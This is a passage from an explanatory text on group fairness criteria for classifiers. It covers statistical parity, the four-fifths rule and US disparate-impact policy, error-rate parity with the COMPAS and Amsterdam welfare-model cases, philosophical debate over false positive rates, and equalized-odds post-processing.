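Defenders can reply that nobody proposes parity as the only requirement. A bank wants its loans repaid, so it has a reason to find the best applicants in each group, and parity only limits how many it takes from each. That incentive matters if the bank could choose well but doesn't bother, but it doesn't help if the bank lacks the data to choose well. Comparing PPVs would reveal the problem, since all of group 1's borrowers repay and only 30% of group 2's do, but the comparison requires reliable labels. The failure is therefore hardest to detect where labels are missing, which is one of the situations where parity is most attractive.

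Dwork and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, which requires a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly. The safeguard needs a measure of how similar any two people are for the task, and Hardt and colleagues object that such a measure can be hard to find.

### The perfect predictor

The other objection is that parity rules out a classifier that makes no mistakes. In the example, a perfect classifier would accept only the 600 qualified members of group 1 and the 300 in group 2. Its selection rates would be 60% and 30%, so it would violate parity. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a classifier "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its outputs match the actual outcomes.

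Under parity, the base rates set a minimum number of mistakes. If the bank accepts n people from each group, with n between 300 and 600, it must reject at least 600 − n qualified people in group 1 and accept at least n − 300 unqualified people in group 2. These mistakes total at least 300 whatever n is, so a classifier that satisfies parity gets at least 15% of the 2,000 decisions wrong.

Better prediction can also increase the gap in selection rates. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap equals (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. As the loan classifier improves, TPR − FPR rises from 0.6 towards 1, and the gap grows from 18 points towards 30. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in their own criterion, equalized odds, because it becomes easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate.

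Defenders of parity reply that the objection depends on the label settling who has a claim, which they deny. If all the applicants have equal claims, predicting the label perfectly is irrelevant. If the recorded label is biased, a classifier that matches it perfectly reproduces the bias. And if injustice caused the difference in base rates, decisions based on a perfect prediction carry that injustice forward. The objection is strong where none of these conditions holds. A bank with accurate records of repayment can avoid the first two, but whether it can avoid the third depends on why fewer people in group 2 can repay, and on whether lending to people who cannot repay would help them.

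### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has used a loose form of parity since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, if a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group, agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". Applied to job applicants, the classifiers above would give these results:

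| Classifier | Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 450 from each group | 45%, 45% | 0 points | 1.00 | Passes |
| Accepts 80% of qualified, 20% of unqualified | 56%, 38% | 18 points | 0.68 | Fails |
| Perfect predictor | 60%, 30% | 30 points | 0.50 | Fails |

The second classifier would pass if it accepted 448 people from group 2 instead of 380, since four-fifths of 56% is 44.8%.

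The rule does not account for sample size. The school lottery for 100 places would produce a ratio below 0.8 between the two neighbourhoods by chance in about one draw in five. But an employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall of 900 women. The Guidelines address both problems by letting agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if the samples are small.

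Software has tended to drop these qualifications. Hertweck and colleagues cite a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that vendors of algorithmic hiring tools treat the rule of thumb as a hard constraint. They also note that the online demonstration of AIF360, a toolkit for auditing models, counts statistical parity as satisfied whenever the ratio is at least four-fifths. Feldman and colleagues give a formal version for classifiers that designates one group as disadvantaged in advance. Hardt and colleagues observe that this version allows that group to have the higher rate. The Guidelines instead compare every group with the group that has the highest rate.

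The four-fifths test bears on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The Supreme Court read the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Failing the test does not by itself break the law. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

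The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step. The second step considers qualifications, because an employer can justify a gap by showing that its test predicts who will do the job well. A perfect predictor of job performance would fail the four-fifths test, but the employer using it would have an excellent defence. The law therefore avoids much of the second objection to parity.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to close a gap by adjusting test scores or using different cut-off scores by race or sex. Employers therefore cannot replace scores with percentiles within each group, but they can look for a different test.

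### US federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has stopped investigating such cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

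The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. On its reading of Title VII, disparate impact is only a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Under that reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed job-related unless shown otherwise. The Office also rejected the validation studies that the Guidelines expect from employers whose tests have an adverse impact. One type of study involves 34 "essential" items of documentation.

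The main argument in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start to make decisions by race, which is also an objection to parity. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The case shows that employers do feel this pressure, but not that every attempt to narrow a gap involves deciding by race. An employer can choose an equally good test with less disparate impact before anyone takes it. The Office would object even to that if the purpose were racial balance, because it regards neutral actions with that purpose as intentional discrimination.

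The opinion did not change the statute. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says private plaintiffs can still sue.

Agencies have had more freedom under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, because Congress never wrote disparate impact into that part of the Act. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department (2026) followed in July. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August,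 according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Uniform Guidelines have lost much of their official support. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed them from its regulations effective July 31, though it still requires selection methods to be job-related. In August the Labor Department (2026) rescinded rules for federal contractors that had incorporated the Guidelines, a change HR Daily Advisor dates to October 26. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the Guidelines altogether. By October the commission had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rescission does not appear to have been final in early December.

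Selection rates still matter as evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. But outsiders may soon have less data, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

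The calculation is the same as under the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and leaves it to others to object to the published results. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it commissions the audit, publishes the result and gives candidates the required notices.

For tools that produce a score, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This tests parity at a single threshold, which may not be the one the employer uses. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in group 1 and 0.6 and 0.4 in group 2, half of each group is above the median of 0.5, so the published impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only people scoring above 0.7 will interview nobody from group 2.

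## Conditioning on one label value: equal true positive or false positive rates

Statistical parity compares whole groups, including both qualified and unqualified people. A bank that wants to know how it treats applicants who would repay can compare only those applicants across groups. TPR parity does this by fixing Z at Y = 1. FPR parity fixes Z at Y = 0, so it compares only people with label 0.

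In pretrial detention, FPR parity means that defendants who would commit no crime if released have the same chance of being jailed in every group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues call this criterion "predictive equality" in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Some writers state these criteria in terms of false negatives. The false negative rate is the share of people with label 1 who receive the output 0, or 1 − TPR, so equal false negative rates mean TPR parity.

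### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose two banks, Elm and Oak, receive applications from the same 2,000 people as before, with 600 qualified applicants in group 1 and 300 in group 2.

| | Elm, group 1 | Elm, group 2 | Oak, group 1 | Oak, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 480 of 600 | 240 of 300 | 540 of 600 | 210 of 300 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 40 of 400 | 140 of 700 | 80 of 400 | 140 of 700 |
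| TPR | 80% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| FPR | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Elm satisfies TPR parity but not FPR parity. A qualified applicant has the same chance of a loan in both groups, while an unqualified applicant is twice as likely to get one in group 2. Oak satisfies FPR parity but not TPR parity, since it rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in group 2 and 10% of those in group 1. Neither bank satisfies equalized odds, which requires both kinds of parity.

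In credit-risk models, 1 often stands for default and for rejection. If the data are recoded this way, the new TPR is 1 minus the old FPR, and the new FPR is 1 minus the old TPR.

| Recoded rate | Elm, group 1 | Elm, group 2 | Oak, group 1 | Oak, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Elm now satisfies FPR parity and Oak satisfies TPR parity, though neither bank has changed its decisions. One therefore needs to know which people have label 1 to interpret the criterion's name.

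Under TPR parity, a bank can still choose carelessly in one group, but more of the harm falls on the bank and less on qualified applicants than under statistical parity. Suppose Elm keeps its decisions in group 1, where it accepts 520 people, and picks at random in group 2. Under statistical parity, it would make 520 loans in group 2. About 364 of the borrowers would default, and the bank would turn away about 144 of the 300 qualified applicants. To reach a TPR of 80% by picking at random, it would have to accept 80% of the group. It would then turn away only about 60 qualified applicants but lend to about 560 people who default. Hardt and colleagues consider this shift an advantage because the bank, unlike the applicants, can respond by improving its predictions.

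### Benefits and burdens

TPR parity suits lending and FPR parity suits detention because each compares groups using only the people with the stronger claim to the better outcome. In lending, these are the people who would repay, and in detention, they are the people who would not reoffend. They usually have label 1 when the output 1 is a benefit, such as a loan, and label 0 when it is a burden, such as detention.

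This pattern has exceptions. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a case by the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a court gives a limited number of vouchers for free anger-management counselling to defendants with a high predicted risk of violence. Men commit more violent crimes on release, so the FPR is higher among men. But here a false positive is a man who gets free counselling he did not need, and few people would think that the court had wronged men. The label, the scores and the gap in FPR could all be the same if the court were deciding whom to jail, and only the use of the output would differ.

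Some outputs benefit one person and burden another. A mammogram that detects a cancer helps the patient, while a false alarm can lead to a painful and unnecessary biopsy. Women with cancer have a claim to detection and women without it have a claim to be spared false alarms, so there is a case for comparing both true and false positive rates. Comparing only one requires deciding which error is worse. In cancer screening, that is normally a missed cancer, which favours TPR parity.

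In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) try to make that decision explicit by giving each kind of error a weight. They minimize the weighted total while keeping the gap in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance, such as five percentage points. However, the formula they print for the false negative rate is the formula for the FPR, and the difference matters in criminal justice. If label 1 means reoffending, equal false negative rates would give future offenders in every group the same chance of a mistaken low-risk rating, but would not guarantee that people who would not reoffend have the same chance of a mistaken high-risk rating in every group.

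### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument over FPR parity began on May 23, 2016, when the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program designed and sold by the company Northpointe. COMPAS scored a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release people before trial.

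ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested him or her for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide told agencies that both deserved more attention than low ones. For the comparison of errors, they used 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records. The results for Black and white defendants were:

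| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasized the FPR. Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. If both groups had had the white defendants' FPR, about 421 Black defendants would have had a mistaken higher-risk score instead of 805. COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of those who reoffended, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffended.

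Northpointe did not dispute these figures, but it replied with a 37-page critique of ProPublica's interpretation. It said the analysis ignored the difference in base rates, and that the relevant question was how often a given score was right. By that measure, COMPAS performed similarly for both races, since about 60% of people with higher-risk scores reoffended in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern at individual scores. For example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

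ProPublica held the true label fixed, or at least the arrest records used to measure it, and compared scores among people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe held the score fixed and compared how often people reoffended. A judge knows the score on the day of the hearing, so Northpointe's comparison bears on whether the judge should interpret a score of 7 differently for a Black defendant and a white one. ProPublica's comparison can be made only years later, but it concerns the people who suffer most from a mistake. Because the base rates differed, COMPAS could not have passed both tests, as mathematicians soon proved.

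The two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them at least twice. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, published that July, cited likelihood ratios (the TPR divided by the FPR) of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and concluded that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table contradicts this. A likelihood ratio is only the factor by which a score multiplies the odds of reoffending, and the odds were lower for white defendants to begin with. With a higher-risk score, the odds rise from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants, which is a probability of 59%, and from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants, or 63%.

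ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, from later in 2016, contains the other mistake. It says that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similarly low scores. In fact, 29% of white defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 35% of Black defendants. White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have had low scores. Neither mistake affects the FPRs.

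Critics outside the company also objected to the analysis. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that Northpointe had built the scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. They also objected to collapsing three risk levels into two. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the gap grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have a high score.

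Flores and colleagues' more basic objection was that psychologists judge test bias by whether a score predicts the same outcome in each group, not by whether error rates are equal. They checked this for COMPAS, as Cleary had done with college grades in the 1960s. Rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They attributed the difference in base rates to defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system, not to the test. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that COMPAS scores exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, but it does not answer ProPublica's complaint, which would stand even if every score were accurate.

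Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year data sets, which many later papers have used. An error in the number of reoffenders would change the base rates and PPVs in the table, but not the FPRs, which count only people who did not reoffend.

Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

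### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to deal with the problem before using its model, Smart Check. The city wanted to predict which welfare applications deserved an investigation, and it hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more invalid claims. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a positive output burdens the applicant. In 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the model. The city had given the journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on its own data.

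According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was nationality or sex, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The original version gave these results:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 33.3% | 39.6% |
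| Mistaken flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The city chose to equalize the share of each group's members who were wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share". It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against comparing the share of flags that were mistaken because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency, not harm to vulnerable groups.

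The false positive share sounds like the FPR but has a different denominator. If p is the share of a group whose applications do deserve investigation, then

false positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

The figures imply that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the non-Dutch FPR would have been 13.7/40.3, or 34%, still well above the Dutch 26%. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one. The city's measure divides mistaken flags by everyone in the group, including people whom the model was right to flag, so it understates the risk to honest applicants more when they make up a smaller share of the group.

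The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The caseworkers the model was meant to replace had a different bias. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

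The city then retrained the model with different weights on its training examples. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among applications that did not deserve investigation, it did the opposite. Characteristics associated with a non-Western nationality therefore became weaker signs that an application deserved investigation. On the test data, the false positive shares of the two nationality groups became almost equal. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and so did the gap in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

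In a mid-2023 pilot, the model assessed all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The gaps reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city abandoned the project that November. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use, but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

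Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of the failure. More than half of the training examples were applications that deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold was therefore probably too low, which would explain the excess flags but not, by itself, why the nationality gap reversed. An error rate depends on both the model and the population it is applied to. Reweighting equalized the rates for people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, but that did not guarantee equal rates for people who applied in 2023.

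### One threshold, unequal error rates

Error rates depend on the population for a reason that also leads some researchers to reject FPR parity. Suppose that every score is exactly right, so that a share r of the people with score r have label 1. Of n people with score r, about n(1 − r) have label 0. The FPR at a threshold t is then

FPR = Σ n(r) × (1 − r), over scores above t, divided by the same sum over all scores

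where n(r) is the number of people in the group with score r. Two groups can face the same threshold and still have different FPRs, because people above and below the threshold may be spread out differently.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a large gap in false positive rates in Broward County. They built their own model of violent reoffending, without race as an input, and applied one threshold that would detain 30% of defendants. This threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. More Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because more of them had prior arrests.

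The average risk differed between the races in that data, but FPRs can differ even when the average risk is the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this by simulating two populations with the same average risk, and therefore equal base rates. One population had more people with risks far above the average, and a single threshold produced both a higher detention rate and a higher FPR in that population.

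Fleisher recounts an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Each of 40 people receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin whose chance of heads is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Expected heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
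| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Expected FPR | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Expected TPR | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |

The algorithm fails both TPR parity and FPR parity, though it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone in room B. Moving the threshold can reverse the gap. At 70%, the FPR is still 30% in room A but falls to zero in room B. Some philosophers object that the example is unlike real prediction, which judges one person by what others have done. Fleisher answers that the labels could come from the past behaviour of other coins made in the same batch, with the same result.

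Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. If police search drivers of one race on weaker suspicion, the evidence is in the marginal cases, the drivers who are only just suspicious enough to search. Researchers usually cannot identify these drivers, so they average over everyone the police searched. Those averages include many drivers far above the threshold and can differ between races even when the threshold does not. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that FPRs have the same defect, and that there is less excuse for using them with an algorithm because anyone with access to the rule can see the threshold. Equalizing FPRs would normally require different thresholds, such as detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. They think this conflicts with holding everyone to the same standard, and they estimate that in Broward County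 it would also lead to more violent crime.

The argument is convincing against treating any gap in FPRs as proof of a double standard, and it applies equally to TPR parity in lending, as the coins show. But it depends on the scores being good estimates of risk. If they are not, a common threshold guarantees little. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves give an example in which 20% of defendants of each race would reoffend and a decision-maker wants to release every white defendant. He sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores everything he knows about white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. He then detains anyone above 30%, which includes some Black defendants but no white ones, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

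In this case, comparing FPRs would reveal a gap that an auditor who saw only the threshold and the calibration would miss. If 40% of the Black defendants are in the lowest category, 40% in the middle one and 20% in the highest, the FPR is 15% for Black defendants and zero for white defendants. The gap would not prove discrimination, since real differences in the distribution of risk could also produce it, but it would be a good reason to examine how the decision-maker calculated the scores.

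### Long's case against FPR parity

The philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal FPRs do not give anyone a complaint of unfairness. Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument in steps in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. A higher FPR in their own group gives people no reason to wish they belonged to another group. If an inequality gives people no such reason, they have no complaint that the procedure is unfair to them. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

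Most of the dispute is about the first step. Long imagines a Black defendant whom a judge detained and who would not have reoffended. The defendant points to the FPRs and says he ran a greater risk of this mistake than a white defendant. Long replies that the defendant's risk depended on his own record and the threshold. If he had been white but otherwise the same, COMPAS would have given him the same score. The FPR is an average over many people with different records, and it does not describe the risk any one of them faced.

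This reply depends on the phrase "everything else". Prior arrests raise a defendant's score. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a particular Black defendant might have had fewer arrests, and so a lower score, had he been white. He would then have a reason to wish he belonged to the other group. Long's comparison holds his record fixed, so it doesn't count the effect of policing on that record against the algorithm. This is close to choosing a Z that contains every input, in which case any rule that ignores race satisfies the criterion.

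Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different objection, that the argument would also defeat calibration, the criterion Long prefers and considers necessary for a fair procedure. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men and only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, whatever the applicant's sex.

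| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

The committee's verdict is far more reliable for men, which Lippert-Rasmussen counts as a failure of calibration. Yet few people would call the committee biased against men. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of passing and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one. By Long's own reasoning, the failure of calibration is not unfair either. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither calibration nor equal FPRs is necessary for fairness, and that adjusting scores to reduce a gap in FPRs could in principle make a procedure fairer. He does not claim that courts should adjust scores this way, since they also have to consider public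 safety and their own legitimacy.

A defender of calibration can reply that if the same verdict means different things for men and women, people will have a reason to treat them differently. An employer who learned these figures would have a reason to prefer a man whom the committee judged qualified to a woman with the same verdict. Fleisher similarly argues that if male college applicants who score 7 graduate more often than women who score 7, admissions officers have an incentive to favour the men. This is a serious practical reason to want calibrated scores, but it concerns how people will use the verdicts, not whether the committee reached them unfairly.

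Long also objects that an algorithm can satisfy FPR parity by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In the COMPAS data, raising the scores of white defendants until their FPR reached 45% would have mistakenly given about 318 more of them higher-risk scores without helping any Black defendants. Castro gives a version in which a court lowers the threshold for rating women high-risk until harmless women get that rating at the same rate as harmless men, which would penalize women for men's behaviour.

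These cases show that FPR parity is not enough for fairness, but lowering the higher rate can also produce parity. ProPublica reported that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova did this with the Broward County data by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. White defendants were no worse off, although a white defendant could still object that a Black defendant with the same score received a lower risk rating.

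### Error rates as evidence

Some writers who accept much of this criticism still think that error rates matter. Nathan Srebro, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on equalized odds, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" in the predictions. On this view, the distribution of mistakes matters in itself. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, so some harmless people will go to jail for the sake of public safety, and it is unfair if they come disproportionately from one race. Long's argument does not settle the matter, because the complaint is about how a policy distributes its burdens, and a policy can distribute them badly even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Loi and colleagues take the same position on wrongful convictions.

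According to Fleisher's summary, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that calibration bears on what one should believe about a person, while error rates bear on what one should do. A judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend needs a score that means the same thing for everyone. But whether to jail people above a given score depends partly on who will suffer from the mistakes. Hellman also argues that a decision can compound an earlier injustice. If discrimination has made rearrest more common among Black people, an accurate score passes the effects of that discrimination on to Black defendants who would not reoffend.

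Fleisher treats every group fairness criterion as evidence about fairness. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person could have worn gloves and an innocent one could have handled the weapon earlier. Similarly, a gap in FPRs can be evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it. The strength of the evidence depends on what else is known. In the coin example, the gap is no evidence of unfairness, because chance alone put people in the rooms. In the COMPAS case, Fleisher thinks the gap is strong evidence and outweighs the evidence of fairness from calibration, because the errors determine who goes to jail needlessly.

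This account handles the counterexamples well, but it is less clear what the COMPAS gap is evidence of. Fleisher says that if a credit score is calibrated, as it should be, and groups repay at different rates, a gap in FPRs is expected and is not evidence of unfairness. The same reasoning seems to apply to COMPAS, whose scores were roughly calibrated in a county where rearrest rates differed between groups. Fleisher answers that injustice produced the difference in rearrest rates, through unequal opportunities, biased policing or both. The gap in FPRs is then evidence of unfairness in the system that arrests and jails people, but not necessarily of a fault in COMPAS. Several defenders of calibration accept this and disagree with Fleisher mainly over whether an algorithm can be fair when the system that uses it is unfair.

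If unequal FPRs are evidence of injustice in the wider system, changing the algorithm may remove the evidence but not the injustice. Fleisher compares this to sticking one's head in the sand. Raising white defendants' scores would make the FPRs equal, but the police would still make the same arrests and judges would still jail the same Black defendants. If fewer Black defendants received higher-risk scores and judges acted on the change, fewer people who posed no danger would go to jail, but the arrests would continue as before.

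## Conditioning on the whole label: equalized odds

Equalized odds requires TPR parity and FPR parity together, or Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y in independence notation.

The output may differ between groups, but only because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. Unlike TPR parity or FPR parity alone, equalized odds does not depend on which outcome the designers code as 1, because it requires both rates to be equal across groups.

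A score R satisfies equalized odds if R ⊥ A ∣ Y. Among qualified people, scores must have the same distribution in every group, and the same must hold among unqualified people. As with any form of conditional parity, every threshold on the score then gives a classifier that also satisfies equalized odds.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. It accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. If a classifier misjudges at most 5% of qualified people and at most 5% of unqualified people in each group, the TPR and FPR can each differ between groups by no more than five percentage points.

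A perfect classifier can also satisfy equalized odds in a very unequal society, because the criterion takes the labels as given, however people came to have them. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, discuss a more demanding principle of equal opportunity, which also requires that people have had sufficient opportunity to develop the qualifications.

Useless classifiers can also satisfy equalized odds. A bank that refuses everyone has a TPR and FPR of 0% in every group, and a bank that accepts everyone has 100% for both. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of acceptance also satisfies equalized odds, as it would satisfy a criterion that conditions on any other Z. A bank that adopts equalized odds therefore still needs a way to find a good classifier among those that satisfy it.

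### Adjusting a classifier's outputs

Hardt and colleagues propose a method that leaves the original classifier alone and changes some of its outputs at random. The bank needs each group's TPR and FPR to set up the method, but only a person's group and original output to apply it.

Each group can be plotted as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier is at (0, 1), the top left corner, and lotteries lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Equalized odds holds when every group is at the same point, and TPR parity holds when every group is at the same height.

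Let k₁ be the chance that the bank accepts someone whom the classifier accepted, and k₀ the chance that it accepts someone whom the classifier refused. The bank can choose different values for each group. A group's new rates are

new FPR = k₁ × FPR + k₀ × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k₁ × TPR + k₀ × (1 − TPR)

With k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 0, nothing changes. Refusing everyone moves the group to (0, 0), accepting everyone moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every output moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). These three points and the original one are the corners of a parallelogram, and the bank can move the group to any point in it. The bank can move all groups to the same point if that point lies in every group's parallelogram. If each kind of error has a fixed cost, the total cost is linear in the two rates, so a corner of the region where the parallelograms overlap has the lowest cost.

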